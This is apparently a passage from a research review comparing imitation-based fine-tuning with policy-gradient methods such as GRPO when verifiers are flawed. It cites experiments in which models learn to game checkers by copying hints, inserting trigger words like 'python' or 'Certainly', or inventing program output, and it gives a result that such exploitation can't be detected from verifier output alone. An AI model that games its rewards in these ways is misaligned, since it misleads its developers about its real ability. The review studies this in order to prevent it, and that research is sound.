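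| | 99% | 94% | 4.5% | 21 |
| Perfect imitation | 100% | 67% | 33% | 2 |

Correct answers become more common at first because probability shifts to them from rejected ones. Later they lose more probability to the exploit than they gain, and end up rarer than before training. On this prompt, GRPO would follow the same path in expectation, but at a different speed, since its expected update is a positive multiple of the same gradient.

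The effect favours correct answers when they start out more common than exploits. If the policy started with 10% correct answers and 5% exploits, the two columns would swap. Policy-gradient training would reduce exploits to 4.5% of responses, while perfect imitation would raise them to 33%. In this model, then, imitation is safer only on prompts where the exploit starts out more common than the correct answer.

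Imitation and policy-gradient training share the same first step but end at different policies, because imitation has a fixed target. When the softmax policy trains on an accepted set with two thirds exploits, the update to $\theta_h$ is proportional to $\frac{2}{3} - h$ and vanishes once the policy's exploit share $h$ reaches two thirds. The ratio of exploits to correct answers rises from 2 to about 2.9 partway through training, then returns to 2, so stopping early can leave the ratio slightly higher than it began. A trainer that discarded the accepted set and sampled again after each imitation step would be doing policy-gradient training.

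Among other simplifications, the model allows only one text of each kind, while correct solutions are usually worded in many ways. If every text has its own parameter, each competes separately. Suppose correct answers make up 10% of responses, spread over twenty texts at 0.5% each, and one exploit with fixed wording makes up 5%. The exploit then gains on the correct answers even though they are twice as common overall. An exploit consisting of a stock phrase or a single symbol would have this advantage over a worked solution.

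### What changes when responses share parameters

In a neural network, a change that raises the probability of one response also affects others. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for this general case, assuming a verifier with no false negatives. Let $g_E$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ be the average gradients of log-probability for exploits, correct responses and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. An exact policy-gradient step makes $q$ grow if and only if

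$$(g_E - g_C)\cdot(g_C - g_R) + q\,\lVert g_E - g_C \rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so exploits spread more easily when they are already common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour exploits over correct responses. In the three-response model, the terms are $-1$ and $2q$, so the threshold is half of the accepted responses. In a network, the threshold can be much lower or higher, and it changes during training.

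The tests used small artificial problems in which a policy chooses among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of the policy's choices. When exploits initially made up 50% of accepted responses, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 10%, it kept rising. The pattern was the same for a linear policy and a small neural network. In another test, changing only the features of the rejected responses changed the outcome even though the initial share of exploits was the same, so that share is not enough to predict the outcome.

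Moya and colleagues then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a table in the prompt. The verifier checked only the last pair of the twelve-digit answer. Each prompt also contained a hint that ended in the correct pair but was wrong before it, so the model could exploit the verifier by copying the hint. They first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, exploiting and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 16 responses per round and no KL penalty.

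Acceptance on test prompts rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of accepted responses that were exploits rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. Correct answers fell from 30.5% of all responses to 2.2%. The same changes occurred with all five random seeds and in runs from a second mixture. Perfect imitation of the initial accepted set would have left about 44% of responses correct. The three-response model predicts the direction of the change but underestimates its size. From the same starting rates, it predicts that exploits make up about 72% of accepted responses when acceptance reaches 99.4%. Copying a hint may have spread faster than the model predicts because it is a single, simple behaviour that works on every prompt.

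This setting favoured exploitation because the model had learned the exploit from demonstrations and initially produced more exploits than correct answers. The experiment shows how quickly GRPO can amplify an established exploit, but not how often exploits arise.

Moya and colleagues also proved that nobody can reliably detect such a change from the verifier's output alone. If two tasks have the same verifier, but every accepted response is correct in one task and some are exploits in the other, training would produce the same responses and verdicts in both. A monitor with no other information would therefore have to reach the same conclusion about both tasks. The argument also applies to imitation. It doesn't rule out detection by someone who knows what the task requires and reads the responses.

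A few correct labels reversed the trend. In one version of the experiment, the trainer received correct labels for a random quarter of the accepted responses, an average of 72 per run. It used them to estimate which parameter changes made exploits more likely, removed the part of those changes that would have affected the overall acceptance rate, and subtracted the rest from the update. Correctness rose to 95.2%. Skipping the removal step worked about as well, with correctness ending at 96.1%.

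### Delay, plateau or collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested a wider range of errors on sums of decimal numbers, where an exact checker could measure the true reward. It trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and added one hand-written error pattern at a time to the exact checker. Some patterns made the checker accept any response containing a certain word. The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems.

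| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

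Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo had not caught up by the end when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false negatives also slowed learning. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

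Systematic false positives did more lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers within a margin of the right one, nearly every response passed by about step 50. Rewards within each group were then equal, so GRPO's weights were zero and learning stopped. Accuracy leveled off well above its starting level, because getting an approximately right answer still requires most of the arithmetic.

The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. The model trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of a normal solution. Training no longer gave it an incentive to improve, but it kept much of its ability. Given 16 attempts per problem, Qwen solved 90.0% of problems, compared with 91.0% after training with an exact verifier. The model trained with "python" wrote a program and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced that behaviour until accuracy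 collapsed.

To separate these cases in advance, the study defines a trigger's *conditional advantage*. This is the average weight that responses containing the trigger would receive if a perfect verifier scored them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing trigger $t$ and $A^*$ is the GRPO weight under correct verdicts. A negative value means that responses with the trigger are right less often than others. The researchers then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of those runs illustrate the pattern.

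| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Solves the problem without the phrase |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase in normal solutions |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase in normal solutions |

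Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while rare ones disappeared because correct answers without them also earned rewards. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread even when they were rare, and led to a plateau. Initial frequency also explains why the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned normally with the "python" trigger. It never wrote the word during training, so training could not reinforce it.

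These results are consistent with the three-response model's prediction that a common exploit is more dangerous than a rare one, but they don't support its threshold. At the start, about 16% of OLMo's responses were correct and 12.8% contained "reason step by", yet it still collapsed. An exploit that is more common than correct answers is therefore a warning sign, but training can still collapse when correct answers are more common.

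Models also exploit a false positive only if it is reliable enough. When the verifier accepted responses with "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the models stopped using the trigger. Using the exact checker at one step in ten mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. The main results also appeared with OLMo3-32B, so larger models can be affected too. All of these experiments used one kind of arithmetic problem and artificial verifier flaws.

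In another experiment, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the trained models, especially OLMo, did worse than when near misses on both sides were accepted. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

### Which flaws do the most damage

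*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which correct reasons matter as well as correct answers. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and the model must explain the decision by citing the features that determined it, such as the tool or the user's level of authorization. A program can compute exactly which features were decisive. The true reward is highest when an explanation cites all of the decisive features and no others.

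Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of flawed verifier and trained Qwen3-4B with each for 150 steps, using REINFORCE and group-averaged baselines. They also measured each verifier's *selection error*, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. The table shows five of the verifiers, with the noisy one at three settings. Paired results come from different random seeds. The true reward was 0.731 before training.

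| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact criterion | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to settle the decision (extra ones cost nothing) | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Citing the decisive features (extra ones cost nothing) | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision, whatever the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The exact criterion, misreading each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
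| The same, 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| The same, 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| The exact criterion, with similar features merged | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

Two verifiers ignored extra features, and the policy exploited both by citing more features. One explanation from late in training cited eight features when three had decided the outcome. With the verifier that checked only the decision, almost every response passed right away, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

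Two other flaws did little harm. Verifiers with one access rule missing ended at 0.875 and 0.840. A language-model judge ended at 0.865, level with the exact criterion. An audit after training found that the judge scored explanations slightly too low but mostly ranked them correctly. GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's average score, so a verifier that scores every response too high or too low but preserves their order gives nearly the right update.

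Arunkumar and colleagues also found that verifiers whose average score was too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those whose average was too low, when selection error and the share of steps with an update were the same. A verifier that overrates bad responses rewards the policy for producing them, while one that underrates good responses mostly wastes training signal. They fitted this relationship after seeing the results, so it needed replication. In new runs with different software, hardware and models, the overrating verifiers again did more damage, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm the size of the ratio.

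The amount of damage did not replicate either. The damage from the verifier that rewarded citing enough features was 0.218 points in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten later ones, and five attempts to explain the gap failed. The starting model's skill did affect the damage. Extra fine-tuning of Phi-3.5-mini before reinforcement learning raised its initial score from 0.672 to 0.764 and the damage from 0.017 to 0.087. Stronger starting models may therefore be more vulnerable, although no model in the study was larger than 4 billion parameters.

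### Random errors and Youden's index

Random errors are the one case in which average error rates predict what policy-gradient training will do. The relevant quantity is *Youden's index*,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}.$$

If errors are random, a correct response passes with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. The expected verdict is $\text{FPR} + J \cdot r^*$, where $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ and $r^*$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The constant FPR does not affect the expected gradient, so training on these verdicts follows the true gradient multiplied by $J$. Learning is slower when $J$ is between 0 and 1 and impossible when it is 0, and training moves in the wrong direction when $J$ is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the corresponding result for methods such as GRPO, where $J$ also sets the sign of the gap between the average weights of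 correct and wrong responses.

Random false positives do little harm on the 5% prompt from the audit example, even though half of the accepted responses are wrong. Each accepted response gets a weight of +3.09 and each rejected one gets −0.32. Because the verifier rejects a wrong response 95% of the time, its average weight is −0.15, compared with +2.92 for a correct response. If the verifier instead accepted the same 5% of wrong responses every time, each of them would get +3.09 whenever the policy wrote it.

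A single average therefore can't describe a verifier with exploits. On the prompt with 5% correct responses and 10% exploits, the verifier accepts every correct response and about 10.5% of wrong ones, so $J = 0.89$. That is almost as high as in the audit example, yet the three-response model ends with 94% exploits. For an exploit that always passes, the relevant comparison is between the TPR and the exploit's own 100% acceptance rate, which the TPR can't exceed.

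The theory has some support for ordinary mistakes. Zhang cites it to explain why false positives did not spread under leaky programming tests, but it also predicts that they would die out, which mostly did not happen.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* uses the same model to correct the update for known error rates. Its *backward correction* replaces the verdict $v$ with

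$$\hat{r} = \frac{v - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.056 and a rejected one gets −0.056. Averaged over the random errors, the reward is exactly 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Dividing by $J$ makes the rewards very noisy when $J$ is small.

The paper's *forward correction* avoids the division and needs only the false negative rate (FNR, equal to $1-\text{TPR}$). It multiplies the gradient of an accepted response by FNR (here +0.05) and that of a rejected response by $\text{FNR} - 1$ (here −0.95). These weights average to zero for correct responses and to $-J$ for wrong ones, so the expected update is again $J$ times the true gradient. Either correction has to replace GRPO's normalized weights. Normalizing the corrected rewards within each group would undo the correction exactly.

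In a test with a real rule-based checker, a small judge model re-examined a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate the false negative rate. With the forward correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.6% for training on the checker's uncorrected verdicts and 30.1% for reversing the rejections that the judge marked as wrong. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the correction raised the average from 41.1% to 43.1%.

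The corrections can also help when errors are not fully random. In another experiment, the verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Training without a correction lowered the average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. The policy could learn to avoid the formats with more false negatives, but it had no pattern to exploit in the false positives, which depended on a hash of the text.

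That test therefore doesn't show that the corrections protect against exploits, and judging by their formulas, they probably can't. Both corrections give every accepted response the same weight, so an exploit that always passes is still reinforced as much as a correct answer.

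## What direct comparisons of the two methods show

The case for imitation so far rests mainly on idealised models and on experiments that used only one of the two methods. A direct test would train the same model by both methods with the same flawed verifier, then count exploits using a more reliable check. A brief search found no such test. The closest studies measure how far the verifier's score diverges from the true reward, or how much a model learns from each method when the verifier is sound.

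### Best-of-n and PPO against the same reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy is optimized more strongly against an imperfect score. Because human judgments were too expensive, they used the score of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. The gold model picked the better response in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices.

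They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways: PPO with no KL penalty, and best-of-n with $n$ up to 1,000 and in one experiment up to 60,000. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. These two curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

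Each method has its own $\alpha$, which sets how fast the score improves, and its own $\beta$, which sets how fast over-optimization reduces that improvement. Setting the slope to zero gives a peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for PPO. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so optimization could go further before the score began to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

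Whether PPO looks safer than best-of-n depends on the measure used to compare them. At the same KL divergence, PPO had gained less true reward and had also over-optimized less. But PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to raise the reward. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of $n$. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against comparing methods by KL, since a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the true reward.

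The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same proxy score. PPO started with the larger gap between proxy and gold scores, so early on best-of-n had the higher gold score at a given proxy score. Later, PPO reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably raise the gold score, and its effect was much like that of stopping early.

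Gao and colleagues selected the best of $n$ responses and scored it, without fine-tuning a policy on the winners. Their experiment therefore did not test imitation, although it is often taken as evidence about it. Fine-tuning could lose some of the selected behaviour or spread an exploit to new prompts. The scorer was also a learned model rating open-ended answers, and such a model can fail in different ways from a test suite or an answer matcher.

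Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, extended this work to ask how the amount of preference data limits optimization. They modelled true rewards as following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the proxy comes from $M$ comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

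where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization only risks exploiting the proxy.

The first half of the bound helps explain why best-of-n uses so little KL. At $n = 1{,}000$ its divergence is 5.91 nats, and no policy with that divergence could gain more than 3.44 standard deviations. Best-of-n with a perfect scorer gains 3.24. This is close to the most efficient use of KL, so much of PPO's KL must come from changes that don't raise the score.

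The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. The highest true reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. Under either formula, the returns diminish quickly. Increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ only from 2.5 to 3.6.

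Aouad and colleagues repeated the analysis with *exponential tilting*, which weights each response by $e^{\beta \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is its proxy score and $\beta$ now sets the strength of optimization. This approximates the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly. The same formula fitted about as well, so selection and idealised reinforcement learning seem to benefit from extra data in the same way. But they did not train a policy; they only reweighted 8,192 responses from the starting policy. In real policy-gradient training, later samples come from a changed policy, which causes the most concern and which this analysis leaves out.

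### Imitation and policy gradients on learned rewards

A few studies did fine-tune on the selected responses, and their results differ on which method works better. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. Their version of expert iteration ran for one round, in which they used best-of-n to select responses to new instructions and then fine-tuned on those responses. PPO used the same kind of learned reward. They ran the comparison both with real human feedback and with language models prompted to behave like human annotators, and the two rankings of methods closely agreed. PPO was the most effective training method. When people supplied the preferences and judged the results, PPO raised the win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 from 44% to 55%, and no other training method reached 55%.

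*RAFT* (2023) reports the opposite result. RAFT repeats best-of-n and fine-tuning for many rounds, so it is a form of expert iteration. Starting from a LLaMA-7B model with an average reward of 0.77, it reached 2.29 with 32 samples per prompt, compared with 2.08 for PPO. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred RAFT's response 66 times and PPO's 14 times. Against a PPO run with half the KL penalty, they preferred RAFT's 44 times and PPO's 32 times. However, the experimenters ran short of memory, so they trained PPO with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters, while RAFT updated the whole model.

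*Back to Basics* (2024) compared RAFT with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group. Both methods used the same reward models and the same number of samples. The win rates below come from GPT-4's comparisons of each method's outputs with reference responses, averaged over three combinations of dataset and model.

| Samples per prompt | RAFT | RLOO |
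|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.1% | 61.3% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 61.9% |

RLOO also reached higher training rewards. RLOO with two samples per prompt matched or beat RAFT with four, because RLOO trains on every sample while RAFT trains only on the best one.

The KL results differ from those of Gao and colleagues. With a weak KL penalty, RAFT and RLOO ended equally far from the starting policy, but RLOO had the higher reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT had a lower reward than RLOO and moved further from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling apparently doesn't always stay efficient when a policy is trained on the selected samples, although the two studies also used different policy-gradient algorithms.

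Random noise added to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than RLOO at the two higher noise levels. Noise can change which response ranks highest, and RAFT then trains on the wrong one. These errors were random, so the result doesn't predict how the methods would respond to an exploit.

In both *RAFT* and *Back to Basics*, the method with the higher proxy reward also did better with the outside judges, so it probably did not get its score mainly by exploiting the reward model. The comparisons probably took place before over-optimization became serious, so they are better evidence of which method learns faster than of which one exploits the reward model more.

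### Inflated verdicts with and without training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that selection alone can produce the kind of inflation usually attributed to training. The verifier was a judge model that had no answer key and decided whether an answer looked right.

In the training experiment, Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics questions and judged its own answers. The answers had to follow a short format that suppressed reasoning and kept accuracy low. Zhou trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers, one that the judge had accepted and one that it had rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead used exact matches with the answer key to form the pairs,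 the acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

The size of the gap depends on how much the policy gets wrong. If $A$ is its accuracy,

$$\text{gap} = (1-A)\,\text{FPR} - A\,(1-\text{TPR}) \le 1-A.$$

The gap can be as large as 80 points when a policy is right 20% of the time. When Zhou let the models reason at length, they were 76% to 88% accurate, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

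The selection experiment involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and Zhou ran hidden tests to find out which worked. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true pass rate by 20 percentage points. When the judge chose among 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge accepted about 88% of the selected programs, so at least two thirds of those acceptances were wrong, and a developer who fine-tuned on them would be training mostly on incorrect programs.

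The judge either passes or fails each program, so a larger $n$ mainly raises the number of problems with at least one passing program. Most of the additional passes were false.

The gap also depended heavily on the judge and its instructions. The table gives it in percentage points for selection among 16 candidates.

| Task | Judge | Instruction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Assess the program shown | 58.8 |
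| Programming | Qwen3-1.7B | Commit to its own solution first | 63.7 |
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | Assess the program shown | 37.8 |
| Programming | Qwen3-8B | Commit to its own solution first | 22.7 |
| Competition mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | Assess the answer shown, strictly | 34.8 |

All four programming rows used the same programs. Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many of them under a strict instruction and accepted far too many under a lenient one. A comparison of training methods therefore has to keep the wording of the judge's instruction fixed, because changing it could easily affect the results more than changing the method.

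Solving the problem first helps a judge only if it can solve the problem, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly couldn't. On the much easier mathematics questions, telling Qwen3-4B to solve the problem first cut its false positive rate on the trained policy's wrong answers to 1.2%. Telling it to recompute the answer, without committing to a result first, left the rate at 72%. In another run, Zhou used a judge that solved each question without seeing the policy's answer and accepted only an exact match. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers during training. This method works only when a program can compare the answers.

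Two of Zhou's findings complicate any attempt to measure exploitation. The share of self-play's wrong answers that Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted rose from 44% to 65%, although only the Qwen judge had influenced the training. A stronger language model is therefore an unreliable substitute for the true reward, and the win rates in *Back to Basics* depend on one. Results also varied by chance. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and not at all in the other two, so a study with one run per method could easily rank the methods incorrectly.

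Zhou's experiments don't show which of the two methods is better, because the training and selection experiments used different tasks and models, and DPO is neither imitation nor a policy gradient. But the experiments do show that avoiding reinforcement learning offers little protection when a judge without an answer key picks the training data.

### How much each method learns from a sound verifier

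If a model learns more from correct verdicts under one method than under the other, it will probably also learn more from incorrect ones under that method. Several studies have compared the methods on mathematics with a verifier that makes few or no errors.

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found that training only on accepted responses performs almost as well as GRPO. Their method, RAFT++, draws new samples from the current policy at every iteration and keeps the correct ones. It also weights each sample by how much its probability has changed since sampling, up to a limit. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it. With LLaMA-3.2-3B-instruct, RAFT++ averaged 27.6%, compared with 24.2% for plain REINFORCE.

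We can infer little about RFT from this near parity. RAFT++ draws new samples at every iteration, so it is close to REINFORCE and should have a similar tendency to amplify an exploit.

Chaudhry tested imitation in its more usual form, with one large batch of samples from the base model. The task was an artificial counting problem in which the model applied filters and transformations to a range of whole numbers and reported a count, a sum or a similar result. Each problem had one integer answer, so the verifier made no errors of judgment. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts, with three random seeds for each method. The mixed set had equal shares of easy, medium and hard problems. The curated set kept the 73 of these that the base model got right between one and seven times in eight tries.

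Accuracy on 300 new problems was 67.3% before training.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Chaudhry tuned RFT more than GRPO, trying nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set of prompts and only one recipe for GRPO. GRPO drew more samples than RFT on the curated prompts, but the two methods drew equal numbers on the other two sets, where GRPO's lead was similar. GRPO's answers were longer, so they more often hit the length limit and scored zero. GRPO stayed 6 to 8 points ahead even when every cut-off RFT answer was counted as right and every cut-off GRPO answer as wrong. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off so many answers that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

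RFT barely improved on the base model in this test, which used the most probable token at each step. With random sampling, RFT raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%. Much of that gain may come from formatting, because a GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%. GRPO with the correct reward reached 70% to 77%.

Most of GRPO's advantage came from hard problems. The base model solved 29% of them, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Only 595 of RFT's 7,961 accepted samples on the mixed set came from hard prompts, so it had little to learn from on these problems. A cap on the number of accepted samples per prompt might have narrowed the difference, but Chaudhry didn't test one.

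GRPO made the model more reliable but didn't enlarge the range of problems it could solve. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved 98% of a test sample and the GRPO models about 96%. Training turned solutions that the base model occasionally found into the usual response. If the verifier accepted an occasional exploit, the same process could plausibly make that exploit the usual response too.

Three rounds of iterated RFT on the curated prompts raised accuracy to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap (3.2 of 10.9 points). This estimate is rough because re-running an evaluation on a different machine could shift accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and because iterated RFT trained for more steps than the single round. The remaining 7.7 points could come from learning from rejected samples, sampling afresh 300 times instead of three, or using a higher learning rate or more samples, and Chaudhry's design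 can't separate these effects.

### Choosing what to hold equal

Chaudhry's result complicates comparisons of exploitation. If RFT hardly changes the policy, it will also hardly increase the number of exploits, and a developer could get the same protection by stopping GRPO early. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this problem with three policy-gradient algorithms and exploitable rewards. Among models with 2 billion parameters, GRPO was the least prone to exploitation but also the slowest to gain reward. At 8 billion parameters, however, GRPO and its variant DAPO were about equally robust, and RLOO was worse than both.

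The three-response model from the previous section shows how a method that learns slowly can seem safe. In this example, the policy starts with 10% correct answers and 5% exploits on a prompt, and the verifier accepts both. Imitation moves the policy only a tenth of the way to the filtered distribution, while a policy-gradient run continues until the verifier accepts 57.5% of responses. The table compares these two runs with versions in which each method is trained to the other's acceptance rate.

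| Training | Acceptance rate | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, a tenth of the way | 23.5% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| Policy gradient, stopped early | 23.5% | 16.3% | 7.2% |
| Imitation, half of the way | 57.5% | 38.3% | 19.2% |
| Policy gradient | 57.5% | 44.6% | 12.9% |

At both acceptance rates, policy-gradient training produces fewer exploits and more correct answers than imitation. Comparing the first row with the last makes imitation look safer (7.8% exploits against 12.9%), but that difference mainly reflects how little the imitation run learned.

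On a prompt where exploits start out more common than correct answers, policy gradient still produces more exploits than imitation when the two runs are compared at the same acceptance rate, but the difference is much smaller. With 10% exploits and 5% correct answers at the start, a full policy-gradient run ends with 94% exploits, while an imitation run that goes halfway ends with 38%. At the same acceptance rate as that imitation run, policy gradient produces 45% exploits.

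Researchers can match the methods on at least four quantities, and each answers a different question.

| Held equal | What the comparison shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Exploits for the same sampling cost | Favours a method that learns little |
| KL divergence | Exploits for the same change in the policy | Methods differ in how much KL they spend on irrelevant changes |
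| Proxy reward | How much of the same apparent success is real | Both methods have to reach the chosen score |
| True reward | Exploits that accompany the same real ability | Needs a reliable check throughout training |

In Gao and colleagues' data, the ranking of PPO and best-of-n depends on what is held equal. PPO looks safer at equal KL, but at equal proxy reward best-of-n is ahead early in training and PPO is ahead only later. *Back to Basics* found that RLOO did better with an equal number of samples, but it measured only how well the methods learned, so it doesn't show which one exploits reward errors more.

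Comparing the methods at equal proxy reward is usually best for this report's question. This comparison shows how much true reward each method delivers at the same proxy reward, so a method gets no credit for failing to optimize. It is less informative when the verifier accepts nearly everything, because policies can keep changing while their proxy reward stays near its maximum. Comparing at equal true reward is more useful to a developer who needs a certain level of ability. In the last example with 10% correct answers at the start, imitation could also reach 44.6% correct, but exploits would then make up 22% of its responses instead of 12.9%.

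Matching on true reward can be ambiguous because a run may pass the same level twice. In the example with more exploits than correct answers, the policy-gradient run did this, and exploits were about twice as common the second time. A study can avoid picking one matching point in advance by saving many checkpoints and reporting both rewards at each.

### The experiment that is missing

In 2024, *Back to Basics* noted that nobody had studied over-optimization in iterative fine-tuning methods such as RAFT, and called for research on it. Studies of expert iteration alone have since reported exploits, but they have no policy-gradient run in the same environment, so they can't show which method is worse.

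Two recent experiments would each need only one more training run to compare the two methods directly. Moya and colleagues used a verifier with a known flaw and a starting model that already exploited it, and they counted correct answers exactly, but they trained only with GRPO. Their second starting model gave correct answers 31.2% of the time, and the verifier accepted 80.5% of its responses. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 98.8%, but only 0.5% were correct. If the model had instead learned to imitate its first set of accepted responses perfectly, about 39% of its answers would have been correct. Fine-tuning the same model on its accepted responses would test that prediction and show whether copying the hint spreads between prompts under imitation, as it seems to have done under GRPO.

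Chaudhry trained a model with GRPO, rewarding any clearly stated answer whether or not it was correct. Accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7% in a single run. An RFT run on responses filtered by the same rule would show whether imitation loses less accuracy, although a policy that already states its answers clearly can gain little reward by exploiting this flaw.

A fuller experiment would also vary how often the trainer draws new samples, from once to several hundred times, while keeping everything else the same. RFT and GRPO differ in how old their samples are and how they treat rejected responses, so a difference in exploit rates wouldn't show which one caused it. Running each sampling schedule with and without the penalty on rejected responses would separate the two effects. Judging by Zhou's Gemma results, each version would need at least five random seeds, and probably more if exploits are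 rare in the starting policy.

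## When imitation itself teaches the exploit

Imitating accepted samples can increase exploitation without policy-gradient training. In 2024, researchers ran expert iteration on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using tasks whose scoring rules rewarded bad answers. After training, the model exploited the scoring rules of unfamiliar tasks 2.6 times as often as before.

### Expert iteration on exploitable tasks

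The researchers wrote eight multiple-choice datasets. They trained on four and kept the other four, which contained more serious exploits, for testing.

| Use | Task | Answer that earned the score |
|---|---|---|
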